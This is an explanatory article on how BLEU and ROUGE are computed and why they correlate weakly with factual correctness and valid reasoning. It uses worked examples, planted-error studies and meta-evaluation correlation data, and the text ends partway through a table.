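# Why BLEU and ROUGE scores correlate weakly with factual correctness and valid reasoning

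## What do BLEU and ROUGE compute, and what were they built to measure?

BLEU and ROUGE are formulas that grade a computer-written text by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Each formula counts the words and phrases that the two texts share and turns the count into a number between 0 and 1, which many researchers multiply by 100. A team at IBM published BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 to grade machine translations, and Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE ("recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation") in 2004 to grade automatic summaries. Both scores were designed to stand in for a human judge.

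Researchers now also use BLEU and ROUGE to score explanations, program code and answers to technical questions. Readers of these texts want to know whether the answer is true and the reasoning valid, but the scores are weak guides to both, largely because of how they are calculated.

BLEU and ROUGE compare a candidate, the text being scored, with a reference, the human-written text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the water level" is a 3-gram. An overlap score is any score, such as BLEU or ROUGE, based on counting the words or n-grams that the candidate and reference share.

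### The problem that BLEU solved

Before BLEU, committees of raters graded translation systems, usually on fluency (or intelligibility), meaning how well the text read, and adequacy (or fidelity), meaning how much of the original's meaning it kept. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues noted in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that committees cost too much for teams that changed their systems often. Their results were also hard to compare, because the raters, texts and scales changed from one evaluation to the next.

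Papineni et al. (2002) designed BLEU because machine translation developers lacked a quick, inexpensive way to weed out bad ideas. Professional translators write one or more reference translations for a fixed set of sentences once, and a computer can then grade any number of systems against them in seconds. BLEU assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and its score measures that closeness.

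### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference. A plain count would be easy to cheat, since a candidate made up entirely of the word "the" would match almost any English reference. BLEU therefore clips the count: if a word occurs twice in the candidate but once in the reference, it earns one match. With several references, the cap is the largest number of times the n-gram occurs in any single one of them. For each length n from 1 to 4, this gives a clipped precision:

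pₙ = clipped n-gram matches ÷ number of n-grams in the candidate

Precision alone would favour very short candidates, because a two-word fragment can match perfectly. The usual counterweight is recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Papineni and colleagues avoided recall because BLEU allows for several references, each with its own choice of words, and a candidate that reproduced all of those choices would be a bad translation. They used a brevity penalty (BP) instead. Let c be the candidate's length and r the length of the reference (with several references, the one closest in length to the candidate). Then:

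BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if any of them is zero.

In a translated pump manual, the reference sentence is "the pump stops when its water level falls below ten centimetres" (11 words), and the candidate is "the pump stops when the level falls below ten centimetres" (10 words). Nine of the ten candidate words match. The second "the" does not, because the reference has only one. Seven of the nine 2-grams match, as do five of the eight 3-grams and three of the seven 4-grams. The geometric mean of these precisions is 0.658. The candidate is one word short, so the brevity penalty is e^(−0.1) = 0.905, and BLEU comes to 0.60. This small difference in wording lowers the score by 40 points out of 100, because a changed word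 in the middle of a sentence breaks every n-gram that runs across it.

The IBM team computed BLEU over the whole test set rather than sentence by sentence. They added up the clipped matches from all sentences, added up the candidate n-grams, and then divided the first total by the second. They also totalled the lengths, so a candidate sentence that is longer than its reference can make up for one that is shorter. Suppose the manual has a second sentence, with the reference "always close the valve before restarting" and the candidate "always shut the valve prior to restarting".

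| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p₁ | 9/10 | 4/7 | 13/17 |
| p₂ | 7/9 | 1/6 | 8/15 |
| p₃ | 5/8 | 0/5 | 5/13 |
| p₄ | 3/7 | 0/4 | 3/11 |
| BP | 0.905 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 |

The second sentence is a good translation, but on its own it scores zero because no run of three words matches the reference. Pooling the counts from both sentences gives a score of 0.45, while averaging their separate scores gives 0.30. When counts are pooled over hundreds of sentences, a zero count in one sentence does not make the whole score zero. Researchers scoring a single sentence with BLEU usually have to apply smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive values.

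### ROUGE

A summary raises a different worry from a translation. It has to leave most of the source out, and the question is whether it kept the important points. If a person's summary shows what those points are, the natural measure is how much of that summary the candidate covers. ROUGE-N is therefore a recall:

ROUGE-N = clipped n-gram matches ÷ number of n-grams in the reference

With one reference, only the denominator differs from BLEU's pₙ. For the first pump sentence, ROUGE-1 is 9/11, or 0.82, and ROUGE-2 is 7/10.

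ROUGE-L replaces fixed-length phrases with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the pump example it is "the pump stops when … level falls below ten centimetres", nine words. Dividing by the reference's length gives a recall R of 9/11, and dividing by the candidate's length gives a precision P of 9/10. The F-measure combines the two:

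F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (R + β² × P)

The constant β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 the formula becomes F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R), which gives 0.86 here. The missing words lower the score less than they did under BLEU, because a gap does not break a subsequence. ROUGE-L still depends on word order, unlike ROUGE-1, which stays the same if someone shuffles the candidate's words.

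### The versions in use

BLEU and ROUGE can each be computed with different settings, and the term "BLEU score" alone doesn't specify all of them. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found that, by convention, the longest n-gram is virtually always four words, there is usually one reference, and the score covers a whole test set. Other choices, such as how to split text into words, were not standardized. Splitting the same text differently changed one translation system's score by as much as 1.8 points out of 100, more than many published improvements. Adding a second reference raised that system's English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25, with no change in the translations. Post released a program, sacreBLEU, that fixes these settings and prints them next to the score.

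Researchers usually report F1 scores for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, although ROUGE began as a recall metric. No experiment motivated that choice, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text. From 2005 the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation contests, instead used recall scores for ROUGE-2 and a variant that also counts word pairs with gaps between them. The survey also cites a comparison in which ROUGE-3 and ROUGE-4 agreed better with several kinds of human rating than the three usual versions did.

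BLEU and ROUGE are still widely used, even after the arrival of large language models. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation details from 3,334 conference papers on text generation published from 2020 to 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the papers on machine translation. In summarisation, the most common metrics were ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representations of their words.

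Researchers seldom explain what they think these scores measure. When Yang's team checked 50 papers by hand, the papers said what quality a metric was supposed to measure in only 21% to 36% of mentions. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood et al., 2024) found that about 77% of metric uses in 110 papers from 2023 came with no reason for choosing the metric. About 63% of the papers with BLEU or ROUGE scores also omitted the implementation details that Post had asked for.

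### The assumption behind the scores

Papineni intended BLEU's single-word matches to capture adequacy, since a translation with the right words has probably kept the meaning. Longer matches were meant to capture fluency, since they show that the words are in a natural order. Papineni added that the references must themselves be fluent and faithful.

Papineni and colleagues found evidence for this difference between single words and longer n-grams in news articles translated from French and Spanish into English. Single words best predicted the judges' adequacy ratings, while longer n-grams better predicted fluency. In these early tests, BLEU as a whole also agreed almost perfectly with human ratings when they compared entire systems.

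The condition about references matters because an overlap score can reflect whether a candidate's meaning is correct only if shared words imply shared meaning and the reference is itself correct. Both conditions are easier to meet in translation. Every system translates the same source sentence, which limits how far the candidates can differ in content, and a good translator can be relied on for a faithful reference.

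A technical question constrains the wording of its answer much less than a source text constrains its translation. Two correct answers may share few words, and a wrong answer may score high because it differs from the reference by only one digit or a "not". A technical answer also has to be true to be correct, whereas a translation or summary is judged by its faithfulness to the source and can be good even when it repeats a false claim.

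Nothing in either formula makes up for this. Both take two strings of words and compute a score from match counts and lengths, without using any facts about the world or rules of inference.

### Factual correctness and reasoning validity

An answer is factually correct if the claims in it are true. The reasoning in an argument, proof or program is valid if each step follows from what precedes it and supports the result.

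*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to grade the reasoning that language models write out before an answer, also distinguishes validity from groundedness, which is agreement with the information given in the question. In the survey's example, the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the question states that he died in 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

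An invalid step can lead to a true conclusion. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the step is invalid because only common factors cancel, and the 6s are digits. The same step turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Someone who checked only the final answers would pass the first calculation and fail the second, though the method is identical. A valid step can also lead to a false conclusion. It follows from "whales are fish" and "all fish breathe through gills" that whales breathe through gills, which they don't.

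Language models often reach correct answers through faulty steps, as in the 16/64 case. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a test in which the share of correct answers with faulty working reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The models tested were from 2024, and the rate for current ones may well differ, but a correct final answer alone can be poor evidence that the steps are valid.

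*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that when people use a model's working to debug a program or to teach, or when a model acts on its own intermediate steps, one bad step can do damage even if the final answer is right. The guide recommends checking the steps mechanically where possible, such as by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. These checks test the step itself, while an overlap score only compares its wording with a reference text.

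### How researchers test a metric

Overlap scores could still track truth or validity indirectly if good answers tend to resemble the references. Researchers test this with a validation study, or meta-evaluation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. Several systems each produce an output for each of many inputs. People rate the outputs, the metric scores them, and the researchers compute how closely the scores agree with the ratings, which they treat as the standard. For code or formal proofs, test results or a proof checker's verdict can replace the human ratings.

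Researchers can compare metric scores with human ratings output by output, which gives an answer-level correlation, or average each system's scores over all the inputs and compare the averages, which gives a system-level correlation. The two can use very different amounts of data. SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, has 16 systems and 100 inputs, so an answer-level correlation uses up to 1,600 summaries and a system-level correlation uses 16 averages. Gao and colleagues tried 12 ways of computing the correlation on SummEval, and no two ranked the metrics in the same order.

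Studies usually report this agreement as a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relationship) to +1 (perfect agreement). Pearson's r measures how close the paired numbers lie to a straight line. Spearman's ρ (rho) applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on order. Suppose judges rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The order is the same, so Spearman's ρ is 1, but the last score is well above the line through the first three, so Pearson's r is 0.90. Some studies instead use Kendall's τ (tau), which compares the answers two at a time. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that the metric and judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

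If a metric's scores have a Pearson correlation of r with human ratings, 1 − r² is the share of the variation in those ratings that a straight-line prediction from the metric leaves unexplained. Papineni and colleagues called this the prediction error. It is 2% at r = 0.99 and 91% at r = 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 over a thousand rated answers is almost certainly not due to chance, but the metric is still close to useless for judging any one answer. The correlation also depends on what the judges rated. A high correlation with ratings of overall quality is evidence about overall quality, and it may come mostly from fluency.

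Truth and validity are often yes-or-no matters, so many studies report a metric's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the metric ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the metric tends to rank negative cases higher. Suppose three correct answers score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in four of them, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

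## Why can a wrong answer outscore a right one?

A wrong answer gets a higher overlap score than a right one whenever its wording is closer to the reference.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference explains why a function is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward: "The function is convex because its second derivative is positive everywhere on the interval." The second derivative is the rate at which the function's slope changes. If it is positive, the slope keeps rising and the graph bends upward, so the reasoning is valid. After lowercasing and removing punctuation, the reference has 14 words.

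Replacing "convex" with "concave" (bending downward) makes the conclusion false. Replacing "second" with "first" instead leaves the conclusion true, but the reason no longer supports it. A positive first derivative only means that the function rises, and the square root function rises while bending downward. Replacing "because" with "since" leaves the sentence correct.

All three candidates get the same scores. Each shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference, and the changed word breaks two of the 13 bigrams, three of the 12 trigrams and four of the 11 4-grams. The four precisions are 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11. Their product is 0.375, and its fourth root is 0.78. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 0.78. ROUGE-L is 13/14, or 0.93.

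A student who understands convexity might instead write "It curves upward since the slope keeps increasing from left to right." This is correct, but "the" is the only word it shares with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0 and its ROUGE-L score is 2/26, or 0.08. Smoothing would raise the BLEU score slightly above zero, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L (F1) |
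| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not" added before "positive" | No, invalid reason | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| "concave" for "convex" | No, false conclusion | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| "first" for "second" | No, invalid reason | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| "since" for "because" | Yes | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| "since" for "because" and "in" for "on" | Yes | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| "It curves upward since …" | Yes | 0 | 0.08 |

The table compares three wrong answers with three right ones. The wrong answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairings and ties in the other two. The candidate with "not" scores highest because the added word leaves every word of the reference in order, which gives it a ROUGE-L recall of 1. The correct answer in the fifth row makes only two harmless substitutions, yet it scores 21 points below the false conclusion.

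### What one wrong word costs

The same arithmetic works for any length. Take a candidate that copies an m-word reference but changes one word with at least three others on each side. Exactly n different n-grams run through that word, so the candidate loses n of its m − n + 1 n-grams:

pₙ = (m − 2n + 1) ÷ (m − n + 1)

When the four precisions are multiplied together, most of the factors cancel:

BLEU = [(m − 5)(m − 7) ÷ (m(m − 2))]^(1/4)

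If a candidate matches an m-word reference except for one word away from either end, its BLEU score is close to 1 − 2.5/m for long texts, and its ROUGE-L score is exactly 1 − 1/m. If only the last word differs, just one n-gram of each length fails to match, and BLEU is [(m − 4)/m]^(1/4).

| Length in words | BLEU, word changed in the interior | BLEU, last word changed | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
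| 10 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A single fatal error lowers the BLEU score less in a longer answer. In a 100-word derivation, one wrong word that invalidates everything after it lowers the score by less than three points out of 100, while three harmless synonyms spread through an otherwise identical derivation lower it by about eight. BLEU also penalizes an error least at the end of an answer, where technical answers often give the result or its unit.

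Other kinds of grader may have similar trouble with long answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tests methods of grading factuality by damaging correct answers. It notes that a small change may be barely noticeable in a verbose answer whose core fact is a small part of the text, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### Why the scores miss the words that matter

BLEU gives every word in the reference the same weight. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) pointed out that omitting a content word therefore lowers the score no more than omitting a function word such as "the". In technical writing, the truth of a claim often depends on a few short words, such as "not", a digit, a unit or a name. If the reference says "5 g", an answer that says "5 mg" is wrong by a factor of a thousand but can outscore one that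 correctly says "five grams", because it changes one word instead of two.

Much of a high score can come from generic phrases unrelated to the subject of the text. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) lists the 4-grams that earned the most matches for the winning English–German system at WMT 2019, an annual machine translation competition. The top one, the German for "he said" with its punctuation, matched 28 times. With heavily reworded references, the most frequent matches were instead phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", with three matches each. The generic phrases were crucial to BLEU scores above 40.

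Neither BLEU nor ROUGE gives credit for synonyms. Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, compared the scores with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning. BLEU had a correlation of 0.31 and ROUGE 0.47. A neural network reached 0.92, though this is somewhat inflated because they had trained it on the same collection of ratings. For 300 sentences, they also tested how well each method ranked other sentences that followed from them, were unrelated to them or contradicted them. BLEU and ROUGE again did worse than the network.

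A single reference is only one of many correct answers, and a candidate can resemble it for reasons unrelated to content. *Polly Want a Cracker* (2019), a study of paraphrase datasets, gives an example that starts from a question about hiring two private detectives to spy on each other. One genuine paraphrase, which used "private eyes", had a BLEU score between 0.2 and 0.25. So did "what would happen if earth collided with a black hole?", which shares only the opening words with the original question. Only real paraphrases scored above 0.3, so a high score was informative in this example. But the comparison sentences were random questions, and a wrong answer to the same question is likely to be much closer to the reference than a random sentence is.

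### Thousands of sentences with the same score

BLEU checks word order only inside each n-gram. Callison-Burch and his co-authors calculated how many ways a candidate can be reordered without losing a match. They split the candidate wherever two neighbouring words do not form a 2-gram found in a reference. No matching n-gram spans a split, so the resulting blocks can go in any order. A candidate with k words and b matching 2-grams has k − b blocks, which can be arranged in (k − b)! ways.

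One example is a translated sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami. It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 matching 2-grams. Keeping those 2-grams intact leaves eight blocks, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, all with a BLEU score at least as high as the original. One of them begins "which will he was , when taken". The words "when" and "taken" matched nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score. Some translations in the same evaluation had more than 10^73 possible orders.

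The number of possible orders shrinks quickly as a candidate approaches the reference. The convexity sentence with one changed word has 14 words and 11 matching 2-grams, which leaves three blocks and six orders. The argument therefore applies most to candidates that share scattered phrases with the reference, as freely worded answers do. It also raises a problem for scoring proofs, because their steps have to come in a particular order. Callison-Burch and his co-authors called it a theoretical point because they had constructed the variants themselves.

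In a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, two systems translated an Arabic news sentence about Kharazi, Iran's foreign minister, who was boycotting a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. Two judges rated each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency. The sentence had four reference translations.

| | Matching 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams | Adequacy | Fluency |
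| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First translation | 27, 20, 15, 10 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Second translation | 24, 19, 15, 12 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

The first translation never mentions that Kharazi will stay away, and its wording leaves it unclear who accused whom. The second has all the facts but words some of them differently, with "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott". Their match counts are nearly the same, but the judges rated the second two points higher. The first came from the system BLEU ranked second. The other came from the system BLEU ranked sixth and the judges ranked first. This is one pair, picked as an illustration, but it shows that the problem occurs in real system output.

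### How far more or better references help

The obvious remedy is to write more references, so that more correct wordings find a match. It works for the right answers that the new references resemble. If the "curves upward" sentence becomes a second reference, a student who writes it scores 1 instead of 0. The wrong answers keep their scores, however. BLEU counts a match with any reference, so an extra reference can add matches but never remove one, and "the function is concave because …" still gets 0.78. (The brevity penalty can shift a little, because the closest reference length may change.)

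Adding a reference can raise a wrong answer's score. A second correct explanation of convexity is "The function is convex because its first derivative is increasing everywhere on the interval." With this added to the original reference, every word, 2-gram and 3-gram of the invalid candidate, which says the first derivative is "positive", occurs in at least one reference. Only one of its 11 4-grams, "first derivative is positive", occurs in neither. BLEU rises from 0.78 to (10/11)^(1/4), or 0.98, while the harmless "since" candidate stays at 0.78. The invalid answer combines the subject of one correct argument with the predicate of the other. Callison-Burch and his co-authors described the same weakness in translation, where a candidate can earn credit for using both "carry" and "take" if one reference translates a source word as "carry" and another translates it as "take". They expected such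 problems to grow with the number of references.

For the 2019 competition, Freitag and his co-authors had linguists paraphrase the official German reference translation as much as possible without changing its meaning. The system that people rated best had a BLEU score of 43.6 against the official reference, but the same output scored 15.1 against the paraphrase. Human raters had given the official reference 85.3 out of 100 for adequacy and the paraphrase 81.8, so the small difference in accuracy cannot explain the drop. Nearly two thirds of the score depended on the original translator's choice of wording.

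The lower scores agreed better with the human ranking of the 22 competing systems. Kendall's τ between BLEU and that ranking rose from 0.72 with the official reference to 0.79 with its paraphrase. Using all four references together gave only 0.75. Freitag and colleagues explain that the paraphrases contribute few matches, most of which the standard references already supply, so adding them hardly changes the result. Translators also tend to follow the sentence structure of the source, so two ordinary references have much the same bias. These figures compare whole systems over 1,997 sentences, so they don't show that a paraphrased reference makes the score of a single answer trustworthy.

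In open-ended tasks, extra references seem to help more. *BLEUBERI* (2025) tested BLEU on requests to chatbots, with references written by language models. BLEU agreed better with people's preferences between responses as the number of references grew, especially when stronger models wrote them. This is probably because good responses to a request vary more than good translations of a sentence, so each new reference adds more wording that the others lack. But people may prefer an incorrect response, and the convexity example suggests that more references alone will not lower an invalid answer's score.

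References can also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT campaigns from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators marked errors in both the human references and the systems' output. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments (mostly single sentences) contained at least one marked error, though part of this range reflects how strict the annotators were. In all three language pairs from 2024, at least one machine system did better than the human reference.

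When the reference contains a mistake, a right answer loses points for not repeating it. Kim and colleagues took 288 English–German translations in which annotators had found no errors and scored them against a different human reference using chrF, which measures overlap in runs of characters instead of words. The average score was 59.9 where that reference was also free of errors and 52.2 where it was flawed. Some of the gap comes from harder sentences, since the second group also scored lower on a metric that never uses the reference.

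### Tests with planted errors

Hand-made examples show that a metric can fail. To measure how badly, researchers add a known error to a correct text and compare the drop in score with the drop from a harmless change. *DEMETR* (2022) did this for translation, using pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a word replaced by its opposite. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (2023), a survey, reports from similar work that standard metrics often have trouble detecting wrong names and numbers.

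*Beyond Fluency* (Palau, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of changes to radiologists' reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. Some were meant to keep the diagnosis, such as synonyms or a standard header. Others changed it by adding or removing a negation or by naming the wrong vertebrae. Synonyms lowered BLEU by 14.2%, and changes to the report's structure lowered it by 12.6%. The same changes lowered the neural metric BERTScore by 6.6% and 11.5%, respectively.

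The dangerous changes lowered the score no more than the harmless ones did. A reversed negation lowered it by 6.6% and a wrong location by 5.3%. Palau and colleagues do not state which metric these figures are for, but it is probably BERTScore, the metric they plot. The reversed negations and wrong vertebrae are clear errors, but some of their other edits are debatable. For example, they count "narrowing" in place of "stenosis" as a diagnostic error, although stenosis means narrowing.

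*REBEAL* puts the errors in the reference instead of the candidate. In one test, a language model reversed the polarity of the reference, so that "improved" became "did not improve". The candidate and reference now contradicted each other, yet chrF fell by only 5.3 points out of 100 on average, and in 6% of cases it rose. Typos that left the meaning intact lowered chrF by 19.7 points. That comparison is not quite fair, because the typos affected between 30% and 90% of the reference. But even at the 30% level, they lowered the score by 13 points, more than twice as much as the contradiction did.

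The most striking result in *REBEAL* needs more caution. When Kim and colleagues swapped the names of people, places or organisations in the reference, chrF rose by 43 points on average. Changing a name normally removes matches, so that alone should hardly raise the score. In their printed example, the "swapped" reference is a different sentence with new wording throughout, so something other than the names probably caused much of the rise.

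Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) use the longest scale of damage in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. They had language models rewrite correct answers at six levels, from a faithful paraphrase (level 0) through a missing detail (level 2) and a wrong name or date (level 3) to a fluent falsehood (level 5). If a metric works, its scores should fall as the damage rises. They measured this with Spearman's ρ, signed so that a positive value means the scores tend to fall as damage rises.

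On questions about Czech local knowledge, BLEU's ρ lay between −0.32 and 0.03, depending on the model, the prompt and whether the text was in Czech or English. In most of these set-ups, the more damaged answers tended to score slightly higher, probably because a faithful paraphrase changes most of an answer's 4-grams, while a wrong date changes only those that contain it. ROUGE-L did better, at 0.23 to 0.39. The failure depends on the task, since BLEU's ρ on news summaries was positive, at 0.21 to 0.72. The damage levels are also only as reliable as the models instructed to damage the answers.

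Eigler and colleagues also compared BLEU with people's ratings of real systems' answers to the same Czech questions and found a ρ of 0.34 for the Czech text and 0.45 for the English. Many real wrong answers presumably look quite unlike the reference and get low BLEU scores as a result. The planted errors test only the harder case, in which the wrong answer looks like the right one.

Other kinds of metric can detect such errors. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a neural metric, trained on people's ratings of translations, that flagged the vast majority of small planted errors. Negations and wrong numbers were among the easiest to find, and a single one could lower a translation's score from perfect to that of an unrelated text. The metric did less well in *REBEAL*, where reversing the reference's meaning lowered its score by 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, while typos lowered it by 0.33.

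## Why do some studies find high correlations with human judges and others almost none?

In 2002, Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of whole systems that translated Chinese into English. The correlation was 0.99 for judges who knew only English and 0.96 for judges who also knew Chinese. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Many were low and some were negative. The formula was essentially the same throughout, so most of the difference comes from how many answers the studies averaged, which systems they compared and what they asked the judges.

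### What 284 correlations have in common

Reiter compared BLEU to the surrogate measures that doctors use. A trial may judge an AIDS drug by how much it lowers the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. This works only if the surrogate reliably predicts the outcome that matters. Reiter used cut-offs from medicine that class a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low. They are based on the criteria of a German institute that essentially disregards surrogates with correlations below 0.70.

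| | Whole systems | Single texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translation | Mostly medium or high | Poor |
| Other text generation | Poor | Poor |

The evidence supports using BLEU in only one of the four combinations. Reiter concluded that developers can use it to diagnose translation systems, but that the evidence does not support using it to score single texts or outside translation. An answer to a technical question is usually a single text and not a translation, so it falls in the bottom right of the table.

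Even for whole translation systems, the correlations varied widely. Each year, the WMT translation competition compared BLEU with people's rankings of systems that translated news between German and English.

| Year | Coefficient | German–English | English–German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Spearman | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | Spearman | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | Spearman | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | Spearman | 0.52 | 0.39 |
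| 2011 | Spearman | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | Spearman | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | Pearson | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | Pearson | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | Pearson | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The figures run from −0.43 to 0.90, even though the metric, the languages and the kind of text stayed the same. In 2009, people tended to give lower rankings to the English–German systems with higher BLEU scores. WMT stopped using Spearman's ρ in 2014 because, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn explain in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), it harshly penalises a metric for swapping two nearly tied systems. The change of coefficient can't fully explain the range, since the highest figure in the table is a Spearman correlation. Reiter worried that nobody could predict from such results whether BLEU would work in a new setting.

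### What averaging does

A simple model shows how one metric can look useless or excellent on the same data. Suppose a metric's score for an answer is the quality of the system that wrote it plus random noise. Quality has a variance of 1 across systems. The noise has a variance of 99 and covers everything else that affects the score, such as the difficulty of the question and the wording of the reference answer.

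If a single score has a variance of 100, of which quality contributes 1 and independent noise 99, its correlation with quality is 1/√100, or 0.10, so it leaves 99% of the variation in quality unexplained. Averaging the scores of 1,000 answers from each system reduces the variance of the noise to 99/1,000, or 0.099. The correlation between the averages and quality is then 1/√1.099, or about 0.95, even though the metric is the same.

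Suppose one system is a standard deviation better than average and another is a standard deviation worse. If the noise is normally distributed, a single answer from the better system outscores a single answer from the worse one only about 56% of the time. The better system's average over 1,000 answers is almost always higher.

Averaging reduces only the noise that differs from answer to answer. Suppose that one of the 99 units of noise variance is a fixed stylistic bias of each system, such as using the same stock phrases as the reference writers. That bias shifts all of a system's scores in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. The variance of the averages becomes 1 + 1 + 98/1,000, or 2.098, and the correlation is 1/√2.098, or 0.69.

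| Answers averaged per system | Correlation, all noise random | Correlation, one unit of fixed bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The bias accounts for 1% of the variance in single scores and has no effect on the answer-level correlation. At system level it lowers the correlation by more than a quarter, and collecting more answers hardly helps. A system-level study can therefore find almost any correlation, depending on how much the competing systems differ in style. Its result is also weak evidence about single answers, because a metric can have a correlation of 0.95 at system level and 0.10 at answer level.

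### Systems that word things differently

A real case of such a bias appeared in NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the source of the Kharazi example. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted the average human scores of the seven entries against their BLEU scores and calculated R², the square of Pearson's r. Leaving out one entry raised R² from 0.14 to 0.87 for adequacy and from 0.002 to 0.742 for fluency.

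The difference came from one entry, which the judges ranked first and BLEU ranked sixth. English speakers who knew no Arabic produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six came from statistical systems that translated phrase by phrase and had learned from the same collection of translated texts. Their developers had mostly tuned them to maximise BLEU.

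The 0.87 correlation describes a group of near-identical systems, in which a higher BLEU score did go with better translations. The relationship disappeared when the seventh entry, a better translator with a different style, joined the group. Comparing answers from different language models, or from a model and a person, is closer to the second situation, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.87 as the true figure and the seventh entry as a flaw in the data.

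Since one unusual entry might be a fluke, Callison-Burch and his co-authors ran a second test with French–English translation. They compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained one on 14 to 15 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that data, choosing the latter because its BLEU score was slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 translated sentences from each system for fluency and adequacy, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested. A rule-based system has not learned its phrasing from the kind of text that supplies the references, so its translations can be right without matching them.

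Mathur and colleagues think this may also explain BLEU's low correlations at WMT up to 2012, when strong rule-based systems were still competing. By 2016 few were left, and people mostly judged them worse than the statistical systems. On this account, the correlations rose because the mix of competing systems changed.

### One bad system can make a metric look good

The opposite error, a misleadingly high correlation, is also common. Suppose people rate four systems 70, 71, 72 and 73 out of 100, and their BLEU scores are 30, 31, 31 and 30. Pearson's r is exactly 0, so BLEU doesn't help in choosing among them. If we add a plainly broken fifth system with a human rating of 40 and a BLEU score of 15, r rises to 0.99, but only because BLEU separates the broken system from the working ones.

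Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2019 WMT data. They marked a system as an outlier if its human score was unusually far from the median, then recalculated the correlations without the outliers.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU's r, all systems | BLEU's r, without outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German | 22 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Chinese–English | 15 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
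| Lithuanian–English | 11 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

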